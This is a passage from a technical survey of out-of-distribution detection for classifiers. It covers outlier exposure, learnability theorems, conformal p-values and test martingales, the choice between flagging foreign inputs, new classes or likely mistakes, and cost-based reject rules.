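For classifiers of CIFAR images, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing the CIFAR pictures. The average AUROC over several other OOD sources rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. For a film review classifier, outliers from Wikipedia raised the average from 0.616 to 0.893. The researchers kept the test sources out of training and didn't tune the method separately for each one.

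The outliers used in training didn't have to resemble the outliers in the test. Training a house-number classifier with natural images as outliers also improved its detection of icons such as emojis, raising the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.998. This is the best evidence that training with a stated alternative can also help detect inputs from unstated ones.

The choice of outliers still mattered. ID images with added noise made poor outliers, because the network learned to recognise the noise and didn't become better at detecting other inputs. More varied outliers also helped. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. It was 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. For text, detection improved when they processed the outliers to look more like the training data, which removed superficial clues that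 the network could otherwise use.

Outlier exposure can also improve a density model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, which calculates an image's likelihood pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10. Like the normalising flow, it assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of only 0.158. They then trained it to assign outliers a lower likelihood than ID images by a fixed margin, and the AUROC rose to 0.758. Because the added loss trains the model to separate the two groups, its score is no longer purely an estimate of p_ID(x).

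### The quantities behind the scores

Another approach adds a class for outside examples, so a classifier of cats and dogs gets a third output, "anything else". This resembles the unknown class in OpenMax, but the network learns it from examples instead of calculating it from distances. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, both this method and outlier exposure would learn functions of only two quantities, P(ID|x) and the class probabilities for ID inputs, p(k|x, ID).

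Let m(x) be the largest of these class probabilities. Written so that a higher value is more suspicious, the three scores are:

- The probability of the added class, which equals 1 − P(ID|x). Energy-based training with outliers gives the same ranking.
- One minus the largest probability among the known classes in the network with the added class, or 1 − P(ID|x)·m(x).
- One minus the largest probability after outlier exposure, or 1 − {P(ID|x)·m(x) + [1 − P(ID|x)]/K}.

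The first score ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio. The second is the probability that the best of the known labels is wrong, a quantity that also appeared in the correction to Chow's rule. The third uses probabilities that follow the formula Liu and colleagues derived for the safest predictions outside the training domain.

The next table applies the scores to the numerical example, with equal numbers of ID inputs and uniform outliers in training.

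| Input | Added class | Best known class, with added class | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| x = 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| x = 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With two classes, outlier exposure gives practically the same score to x = 0 and x = 10, because an input can get a probability of 50% either by being an ID input midway between the classes or by being an outlier. The problem is smaller with ten classes, because an ID input with two plausible labels may still get nearly 50% for each, while an outlier gets about 10% for every class.

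### Performance on other foreign sources

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods using the same network design and training schedule, with outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table shows FPR@95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The average covers seven collections that the researchers hadn't used in training, including CIFAR-100.

| Method | Average | OpenImages | CIFAR-100 |
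|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 53.0% | 63.7% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2% | 3.5% | 54.1% |
| Added class, probability of that class | 18.8% | 0.05% | 72.0% |
| Added class, best known class | 16.5% | 1.7% | 55.2% |
| Separate binary classifier | 23.5% | 0.0% | 83.8% |

All four methods that used outliers did much better on average than the ordinary classifier. Across five combinations of datasets, the versions that learned both tasks in one network had average FPR@95 values of about 18% to 20%, compared with 61% for the ordinary classifier. The choice among these methods therefore matters less than using outliers at all.

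CIFAR-100 is the important exception. The separate binary classifier detected new OpenImages photographs almost perfectly but accepted 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, far more than MSP did. One likely reason is that both CIFAR collections overlap with 80 Million Tiny Images, so a classifier that recognises the style of those pictures will accept both. The likelihood ratio remains the best possible score for OpenImages, but it is poor at detecting new classes in familiar-looking pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the score based on the highest-scoring known class when the user doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect, since it depends less on the choice of outliers.

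Li and colleagues tested the added class under harsher conditions. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class, and tested it on the remaining classes. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not accurately detect hamsters and mice, because they are closer to porcupines than to anything in the unseen class. Li and colleagues conclude that an added class works only if the training outliers closely resemble the outliers that appear in use.

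This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The experiment used only two classes of outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues found large gains from variety, as well as some success with quite different test inputs. But an unfamiliar input that resembles a known class more than it resembles any outlier will probably be wrongly accepted as known, as the experiment shows and the CIFAR-100 results confirm on a larger scale. Li and colleagues add that in some applications, such as autonomous driving, the unfamiliar inputs may be different each time, so no collection of outliers can represent them all.

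Outlier exposure may also make a classifier worse at its original task. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with outliers from the TIN-597 collection. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits. They then tested the networks on familiar classes under covariate shift, using two other collections of photographs and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by over 10%, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

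Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no change in ordinary accuracy, which was 95.2% without outlier exposure and 95.1% with it. The studies used different networks, outliers and image alterations during training, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't test accuracy under covariate shift, so their results don't contradict the larger loss there.

The formula for ideal outlier exposure doesn't predict a loss of accuracy either. It moves every class probability towards 1/K in the same proportion, so the most probable class stays the same. Any loss must come from the features that a real network learns. The network may treat blur or an unusual style as a sign of an outlier and make less use of the visible parts of the object. It would then detect foreign inputs better but mislabel more of the familiar objects whose appearance has changed.

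### Detection without a stated alternative

If representative outliers are hard to collect, it would be better to learn from ID data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) studied when this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC.

The definition of learnability starts with a set of situations, each with an ID source, an OOD source and a base rate. A learning algorithm receives only ID examples and must choose a classifier from a given family. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible within the family as the number of examples grows, with the same guaranteed rate of improvement for every situation in the set.

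If the set includes every possible situation, detection isn't learnable with any family that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. The main idea of the proof needs only an overlap between the sources and an unknown base rate. Take the narrow source in the numerical example, and count only errors in separating ID from OOD:

1. At a base rate of 1%, the best rule accepts everything and is wrong 1% of the time.
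2. At a base rate of 50%, the best rule flags inputs from 1.04 to 2.96 and is wrong 19% of the time. Accepting everything would be wrong 50% of the time.
3. The ID training examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no means of knowing which rule to choose. The rule for 50% would be wrong about 33% of the time at a base rate of 1%.

More ID examples don't help, because they contain no information about the base rate. In the general proof, a successful algorithm would have to find one classifier that is nearly the best both for ID inputs alone and for OOD inputs alone. Accepting everything is perfect for ID inputs and flagging everything is perfect for OOD inputs, but no rule is perfect for both where the sources overlap.

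AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but the ranking it requires still depends on the source. A source concentrated near 2 and another concentrated near 10 require opposite rankings of the inputs 2 and 10. Fang and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the sources, detection isn't learnable under AUROC for any family of scores in which two rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

Ruling out overlap doesn't guarantee that learning is possible. Fang and colleagues show that for standard fully connected networks, learning is possible for every pair of non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, since a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. But when there is one known class, the family must also contain almost every possible way of dividing these inputs into ID and OOD,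 so the result is far from a practical guarantee.

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible ID sources and the inputs are bounded, the requirement is what they call compatibility. For each ID source, a single classifier must be nearly the best both on that source's inputs and on those of every OOD source that may accompany it. Restricting the OOD sources can make such a classifier possible.

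The clearest case is far OOD, where every possible OOD input is more than some distance τ from every possible ID input. With enough training examples, almost every new ID input will have neighbours closer than τ and no OOD input will, so the nearest-neighbour score separates the two groups. Fang and colleagues state that this method succeeds in the limit if the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are learnable. In near OOD, the OOD inputs closely resemble ID ones and the sources may overlap. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question whether detection is feasible in this case.

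Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are too pessimistic because detectors often work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one guarantee for all situations, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary between situations. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. But a user who doesn't know which situation applies may not know whether the training set is large enough. The weaker requirement also can't resolve the example with two base rates, where even unlimited ID data wouldn't settle the choice.

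These theorems rule out a guarantee for every foreign source, but they don't imply that detectors based on density or distance must fail. A method that doesn't specify an alternative must still rely on some restriction on the possible sources. That restriction can be weaker than a complete description of p_OOD(x), because a detector only has to rank inputs correctly. For example, a density threshold is optimal for a uniform source and for any other source whose likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) falls steadily as p_ID(x) rises, and its user needn't know which of these sources is the real one.

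## A statistical test with a fixed false-alarm rate

A statistical test needs only the training source, whereas a likelihood ratio also needs a second source, and the choice of that source can reverse the ranking of the inputs. On the seventh account, an input is OOD if the probability that an ordinary input would have a score at least as extreme is below α, a false-alarm rate that the designer sets in advance.

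A density threshold with α = 5% has a fixed false-alarm rate if the designer knows p(x) exactly. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s, gives the same rate without any knowledge of the distribution.

### Exchangeability

The hypothesis under test is that the new input is exchangeable with held-out training data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers from 1 to n,

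(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n))

Variables are exchangeable if every order of the same values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. For example, any card in a shuffled pack is equally likely to come first or last, but an ace in first place makes an ace in second place less likely.

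### The conformal p-value

The test has four steps:

1. Split the ID data into a training set and a calibration set of n inputs. Use only the training set to build the score.
2. Compute the scores s₁, …, sₙ of the calibration inputs, where a higher score is more suspicious.
3. For a new input x, compute

   p = [1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)] / (n + 1)

4. Flag x if p is at most α.

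If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The test flags this input at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. At α = 5%, the test flags the input only if its score is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without the 1, an input with the highest score would get a p-value of 0, although one ordinary input in 100 has the highest score.

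This argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any score, including densities and distances in feature space. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, suggest that OOD researchers design the scores and that conformal prediction provides the way to interpret them. However, the score must treat calibration inputs and new ID inputs alike. If the designer also trains the score on the calibration inputs, those inputs will tend to look more ordinary than new ID inputs, and the false-alarm rate can rise above α.

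### Detection power

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test detects anything. The next table shows typical p-values for two scores in the numerical example, each with 99 calibration inputs.

| Input | p-value with MSP | p-value with density |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| x = 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| x = 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both tests have a false-alarm rate of 5% at α = 5%. If every foreign input were at 10, the density test would detect all of them and the MSP test none. Neither score can detect class C.

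In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) found equally large differences on real data. They used an isolation forest to score inputs from seven benchmark datasets and aimed for at most 20% false alarms among the flagged inputs. The average share of false alarms never exceeded 20.2%, but the tests found 98% of the outliers in the Shuttle data, 68% in a set of credit card transactions, 1% in the Cover data and none in the ALOI data.

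### Variation between calibration sets

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. A designer usually has only one, and if its highest scores happen to be unusually low, the test will flag too many ordinary inputs for as long as the system uses that set.

If there are no ties, the false-alarm rate varies across randomly drawn calibration sets according to an exact Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 5%, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 9,999 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is only 0.2 points.

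Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 extra SVHN house-number images. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, set α to 10% and measured each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The rates varied around 10%, closely following the Beta distribution.

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. They raise the p-values so that, for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, the false-alarm rate is no higher than promised at any threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. Larger p-values lead to fewer detections. In the test on mammography data, the share of outliers found fell from 18% to 6%.

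Even with a perfect calibration set, the test guarantees its false-alarm rate only on average over inputs. In the numerical example, the density test flags every B above 5, so these rare but legitimate inputs have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Many inputs and few outliers

The probability that an input with a p-value of 0.04 is ID depends on the base rate and on how often OOD inputs get such a score, so it need not be 4%.

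As in the earlier FPR@95 example, most flags are wrong when outliers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers and the test detects 80 of them, a 5% false-alarm rate also produces 495 false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that, besides the cost of investigating them, frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in a system.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. To keep it below a target α among m inputs, the user finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the target is 20% and the score gives 80 of the 100 outliers p-values of 0.002 or less. About 20 ordinary inputs will also get such values by chance. The procedure then flags about 100 inputs, of which 80 are outliers.

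This requires a large calibration set, because a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs. Reaching 0.002 requires at least 499 calibration inputs. If only one of the 10,000 inputs stood out, its p-value would have to be 0.00002 or less, which requires at least 49,999 calibration inputs.

The p-values are also not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If the highest scores in that set are too low, every new input looks more suspicious than it should. Many procedures for multiple tests assume independence, but Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still keeps the false discovery rate below the target, on average over calibration sets. In a single application, the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms can exceed the target. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal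 Inference* (2026) gives bounds on this share.

### Empty prediction sets

The same p-values can help choose a label. For each known class, the system tests whether the input is exchangeable with calibration examples of that class. The prediction set contains the classes that the test doesn't reject. If the input belongs to a known class, the set contains that class with probability at least 1 − α. An empty set means the input looks unusual for every class. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) treats an empty set as a sign of an outlier.

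In the numerical example, the score is the distance from the class mean and the calibration sets are very large. The table shows the prediction sets for two values of α.

| Input | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Empty | A and B |
| x = 2 | B | B |
| x = 10 | Empty | Empty |

The input x = 0 is two standard deviations from each mean, so its p-value for both classes is 4.6%. A small change in α can therefore change the test's result from "both classes are plausible" to "neither class is plausible".

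Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, chooses the score with the help of unlabelled test inputs. For each class k, a binary classifier learns to distinguish training examples of k from test inputs. This approximates the ratio

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / [f_k(x) + f_test(x)]

where f_k is the density of class k and f_test is the density of the test inputs. A low ratio for every class marks a region where the test data contain more inputs than the known classes can explain.

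They compared three scores on simulated data with ten features. The two known classes differed in the first feature, while the outliers had unusual values in the second. With α = 5%, each method's prediction sets contained the correct class for 94% to 97% of inputs from the known classes. The shares of outliers with an empty set were very different:

- 20% for a score that compares each class with the training data as a whole. This score closely resembles a class probability, so it makes little use of the second feature.
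- 46% for the density of each class.
- 84% for BCOPS.

In a test on network traffic, the classifier learned normal connections and two kinds of attack. BCOPS gave an empty set to 97.3% of attacks of other kinds, while an ordinary random forest labelled more than half of them as normal. But BCOPS had about 180,000 unlabelled test connections to learn from, and Guan and Tibshirani acknowledge that a single new input provides little information about f_test.

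### A reject option with an error rate

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction sets to decide when a two-class system should withhold its label. The system accepts a prediction only if the set contains exactly one class. It rejects the input as novel if the set is empty and as ambiguous if the set contains both classes. Unlike this method, Chow's rule requires correct class probabilities.

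The error rate of the accepted labels follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the overall probability that a set omits the correct class. An empty set always omits it, and a set with both classes never does. If P(E) is the probability of an empty set, P(S) the probability of a set with one class, and σ the error rate among the latter, then

ε = P(E) + σ · P(S), so σ = [ε − P(E)] / P(S)

At ε = 5%, the method in the numerical example rejects 2.9% of inputs, all because of empty sets, and 2.1% of the accepted labels are wrong. At ε = 1%, it rejects 7.7%, mostly because both classes are plausible, and 0.5% of the accepted labels are wrong.

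A user can estimate σ without correct labels by counting the empty and single-class sets. The formula is exact only when the system learns the correct label after each prediction and breaks ties at random. With a fixed calibration set, the guarantee again depends on which inputs that set contains.

The formula also assumes exchangeability. If a tenth of 1,000 inputs were at x = 10, about 126 sets would be empty, and the estimate of σ at ε = 5% would be −9%. An error rate can't be negative, so we could at least tell that something had changed. If half of B's share went to class C instead, the estimate would still be 2.1%, but about 27% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

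### Single inputs, batches and streams

A test on a single input can't show that the source has changed, because even an extreme input may be a rare one from the old source. One ordinary input in 20 has a p-value of 0.05 or less. Repeated observations give much stronger evidence. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, the chance of 12 or more flags among 100 ordinary inputs is 0.4%.

A batch can also reveal a change even when no single input looks suspicious. Suppose the foreign source is the narrow one from the earlier comparison, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The density test flags almost none of these inputs, but about 82 in 100 have p-values above 0.5. With a very large calibration set, the chance that 80 or more of 100 ordinary inputs have p-values above 0.5 is less than one in a billion.

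Smaller calibration sets make batch tests less reliable. If chance has raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, the probability of 12 or more flags rises from 0.4% to 10%. Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's test, a standard method of combining p-values, fails for this reason. With large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test set to a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5% on average, and about 72% or higher for one calibration set in ten. Bates and colleagues also derived a correction.

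On real data, they tested batches with Fisher's method and their usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate. They detected 60% of the batches containing outliers for mammography and 18% for Cover, whereas the tests on individual inputs had found 18% and 1% of the outliers. The batch tests did this with a stricter target for false alarms, 10% instead of 20%. They have higher power, but the user learns only that a batch contains outliers, not which inputs they are.

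A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence over a continuous stream. It compares each new input with all the earlier ones to get a p-value, p, which settles a bet. Say a gambler starts with £1 and multiplies the money by 2(1 − p) after every input. If the stream is exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. The money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so an alarm at £20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole stream, instead of 5% for each input. Five consecutive p-values of 0.05 would raise the money to about £25 and trigger the alarm.

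The choice of bet determines which changes the test can detect. The multiplier 2(1 − p) increases the capital when p-values are small but would usually reduce it on the narrow source, whose p-values are large. *Betting on Moments* (2026) extends a simple betting method, which detects only shifts in the mean, to also respond to other changes in the distribution of p-values. If correct labels are available, the bets can also target particular kinds of shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) splits a martingale into two factors, one for label shift and one for concept shift.

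A stream test can miss a change that happened before the stream began. If every input comes from the same foreign source, the inputs are exchangeable and the gambler can't expect to profit. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows this failure in simulations. Detection improved when the shift came shortly after the start, but the test still detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of runs. The paper also notes that these martingales don't generally distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

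## Whether to flag foreign inputs, new classes or likely mistakes

A detector can notice that the inputs have changed even when the classifier still labels them correctly. Whether it should raise a flag in that case depends on what the flag is for. Researchers have given three answers:

- Source detection: flag every input that comes from a source other than the training source.
- New-class detection: flag inputs from classes absent from training, and try to label everything else correctly, however much its appearance has changed.
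- Failure detection: flag every input that the classifier labels wrongly, whatever the reason.

A single paper can switch between these aims. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first describe the task as finding inputs outside the training categories, which is new-class detection. When they compare it with open-set recognition, their description fits source detection, because it covers any data that differ from the training distribution, including familiar classes from another domain.

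### The three aims on the same inputs

Suppose a car's camera system has learned to recognise deer, dogs and pedestrians from photographs taken by one type of camera.

| Input | Source detection | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer filmed by a new camera, labelled "deer" | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Deer filmed by a new camera, labelled "dog" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
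| Blurred deer from the original camera, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Kangaroo, labelled "deer" | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The kangaroo's label is wrong but harmless, because the car should brake for either animal. All three aims still require a flag. Only a rule that accounts for the consequences of a wrong label would accept the label.

The best argument for source detection is that a measured accuracy applies only to the source of the test data. If the system labelled 98% of test photographs correctly, its accuracy with a new camera might be 97% or 60%, and nobody can tell without new labels. A flag warns the engineers that the old figure may no longer hold. It can also reveal a fault that matters in itself, as with the unexplained transients in Smyth's antenna data.

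Most sources change a little all the time, and many of the changes are harmless. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to cope with noisy images or scans from another hospital, not just flag them. Designers try to build in this tolerance. For example, a convolutional network is designed to respond in much the same way when an object moves across the picture. If a network ignores a change, its class probabilities can't reveal it, so source detection needs other information.

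New-class detection avoids this conflict in principle, since it seems reasonable to generalise when a known label is still correct and to flag an input when none is. In practice, training a model to do one can make it worse at the other. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images in Li and colleagues' tests. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite a similar result by Harun and colleagues on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to bunch around their mean. Stronger collapse improved OOD detection but worsened generalisation to OOD data. A separate detector that leaves the classifier unchanged would avoid this damage.

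New-class detection misses mistakes on known classes. It accepts both deer that the system labelled "dog", even though the car may respond wrongly to them.

### The case for failure detection

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that the stated purpose of most OOD detection research is already to detect failures. Papers typically begin with the danger that a classifier will fail silently in medicine or driving, then test whether a score separates one dataset from another. In such a test, a detector gets credit for accepting an in-distribution image that the classifier mislabels.

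Jaeger and colleagues also object that "outlier" has no clear meaning when appearance changes gradually. People may disagree about how much blur makes a photograph foreign, but they can check whether the classifier labelled it correctly. In their example, a classifier is trained to distinguish apes from bears. An ape of a kind missing from the training set may be an outlier, but a failure detector should still accept it if the classifier answers "ape", because that label is correct. A meerkat or a house number belongs to neither class, so the detector should always flag it.

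They accept source detection where there is no classification task, as in much of anomaly detection. Their argument applies to detectors meant to protect a particular classifier.

A drawback of failure detection is that the correct set of flags depends on the classifier, so it changes with every new version. Checking the detector also requires labelled examples of the shifts that will occur in use. A detector that worked well on blur and snow might miss mistakes caused by a new camera.

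Comparing failure detectors is also hard because a method may change the classifier as well as the score. The next table shows two hypothetical systems, each with four inputs listed from most to least confident.

| System | Labels, most confident first | AUROC for separating right from wrong labels | Average error rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Right, right, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.15 |
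| Q | Right, right, wrong, wrong | 1.00 | 0.21 |

System Q ranks its mistakes perfectly but makes more of them than P. The last column averages the error rates from accepting one, two, three and all four inputs, which for P are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this average, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), because it accounts for both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

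One study compared methods from several fields on ordinary images, altered images and new classes. No method from the literature beat the simple softmax baseline across the whole range. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that simple probability scores best detected misclassified ordinary images, while other scores did better under many shifts.

When testing new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so that those mistakes don't obscure the results. This separates the two kinds of failure, but a working system has to handle both with one accept-or-reject rule.

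### Whether common methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data is misconceived, because neither label uncertainty nor distance in feature space shows whether an input came from a different distribution. In their view, larger networks, ensembles and combinations of scores may improve the results without fixing this problem.

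The numerical example supports the thesis for label uncertainty, because its class probabilities are exact and still give no warning at x = 10.

The strongest reply is that many users aren't asking where an input came from. Someone who wants to avoid wrong labels has good reason to reject x = 0 and to accept a correctly labelled scan from another hospital. For that purpose, label uncertainty is the right quantity when inputs come from known classes. Li and colleagues' own preference for generalisation under mild changes of appearance supports this reply, because a perfect source detector would flag every scan from the other hospital.

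This reply does not justify using the scores to detect new classes, because class probabilities are meaningful only if the input belongs to a known class. But the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which Li and colleagues recommend estimating, is also not enough for a user who wants to avoid mistakes. A blurred photo of a deer from the original camera is unlikely to be OOD but likely to be mislabeled.

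### The optimal rule when everything is known

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out how to combine the two risks. Their cost-based model extends Chow's. Rejecting an ID input costs t, labelling an OOD input costs c_label, and rejecting an OOD input costs c_reject. With known distributions and costs, the optimal rule assigns the best known label unless

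r(x) + d · [π/(1 − π)] · g(x) > t

in which case it rejects the input. The terms are:

- r(x), the expected loss from the best label if x is ID. If every error costs 1, this is 1 − m(x), where m(x) is the largest class probability.
- g(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), the likelihood ratio.
- π, the base rate of OOD inputs. A base rate of 0.1 gives π/(1 − π) = 1/9.
- d = c_label − c_reject, the extra cost of labelling an OOD input instead of rejecting it.

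The proof compares the two actions at each input separately, since the total expected cost is a sum over inputs:

1. Labelling x contributes π·p_OOD(x)·c_label + (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·r(x). The OOD part is the same for every label, so the best label is the one an ordinary optimal classifier would choose.
2. Rejecting x contributes π·p_OOD(x)·c_reject + (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·t.
3. Rejection is cheaper if π·p_OOD(x)·d + (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·[r(x) − t] is positive.
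4. Dividing by (1 − π)·p_ID(x) gives the rule. Where p_ID(x) is zero, g(x) counts as infinite and the rule rejects.

If there are no OOD inputs, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If rejection always has loss t and every label on an OOD input has loss 1, the rule becomes "reject if 1 − m(x)q(x) > t", where q(x) is the probability that x is ID. This corrects Chow's rule for inputs outside the known classes.

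The numerical example uses a base rate of 0.1 and a loss of 0.2 for rejecting an ID input. The loss is 1 for labelling an OOD input and 0 for rejecting it, so d = 1. The table uses the likelihood ratios for the uniform source and for the narrow source around 2.

| Input | r(x) | Score, uniform source | Score, narrow source |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.50 | 0.55, reject | 0.50, reject |
| x = 2 | 0.0003 | 0.01, accept | 0.44, reject |
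| x = 10 | About 0 | 10¹², reject | About 0, accept |

The rule rejects x = 0 under both alternatives because the label is uncertain there regardless of the OOD source. Its decisions on the other two inputs depend entirely on the stated source.

With the uniform source, the rule rejects inputs within 0.42 of the midpoint and inputs beyond ±4.31. Its average loss is 0.037 per input, compared with 0.043 for the best threshold on the likelihood ratio alone, 0.114 for the best threshold on label uncertainty alone, and 0.12 for accepting everything. In this case the likelihood ratio alone achieves most of the reduction in loss, but neither score alone does as well as the rule.

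### What the costs leave out

The theorem shows how to trade off likely mistakes against likely OOD inputs, but only after someone has specified the sources, the base rate and the loss for each outcome. Whether to flag new classes or all foreign inputs is a choice about what p_OOD contains and what loss to assign to each outcome.

If class C is the OOD source, the rule's decisions depend heavily on C's base rate and the cost of mislabelling it. At a base rate of 0.1, the score at x = 2 is 0.22, slightly above the rejection cost. The rule then rejects every input whose best label is B, so the system never uses that label. At any base rate below about 0.09, the rule accepts x = 2. It also accepts x = 2 at a base rate of 0.1 if labelling a C as B costs only 0.1 more than rejecting it, because the score falls to 0.02.

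This is how the rule can accept a kangaroo labelled "deer". But Franc and colleagues assign the same loss to every label on an OOD input. Labelling the kangaroo "deer" may be harmless while labelling it "dog" is not. A model with different losses for the two would sometimes have to change which label it predicts, as well as whether it rejects the input.

The model also has no correct label for any OOD input, so it doesn't suit known objects with a new appearance. If the inputs around 10 are all changed members of B, then B is the right label for them, and rejecting them discards a correct answer. The designer must either include these inputs in the ID distribution or assign a lower loss to correct labels on them.

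The losses from different mistakes can be hard to state in common units, so Franc and colleagues also consider a version with performance limits. The designer minimizes the error rate on accepted ID inputs while accepting at least a chosen share of ID inputs and at most a chosen share of OOD inputs. The optimal score is again r(x) plus a multiple of g(x), but the limits now determine the multiple and the threshold.

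They illustrate this with three overlapping classes on a line and an OOD source concentrated at the centre of one class. The system must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the likelihood ratio alone, 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs get the wrong label. The best combination reduces this to 13.3%. Label uncertainty alone can't meet both limits. The likelihood ratio and the best combination have the same AUROC, 0.88, because AUROC doesn't count labelling mistakes on ID inputs.

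*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) uses another formulation that requires no base rate. It minimises a weighted average of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted, with a lower limit on the share of ID inputs accepted. With weight α on the OOD term and a limit of 90%, the multiplier of g(x) is 0.9α/(1 − α). The base rate should still influence the choice of α. To get the numerical example's multiplier of 1/9, for instance, the designer would have to choose an α of about 0.11.

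### Estimating the two scores

In practice, the designer has to estimate both r(x) and g(x). An ordinary classifier's softmax probabilities estimate r(x). The likelihood ratio g(x) is harder to estimate. The 2024 paper proves that ID data alone can't guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible OOD source, unless the designer allows only one way of choosing which inputs to accept. This extends Fang and colleagues' result to systems that must also avoid mistakes on ID inputs.

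The paper's method, POSCOD, therefore also uses unlabelled inputs recorded during deployment. A binary classifier learns to distinguish them from the ID training data, which gives the ratio between the two densities. If a share π′ of the recorded inputs is OOD, then

p_deployment(x)/p_ID(x) = π′·g(x) + 1 − π′

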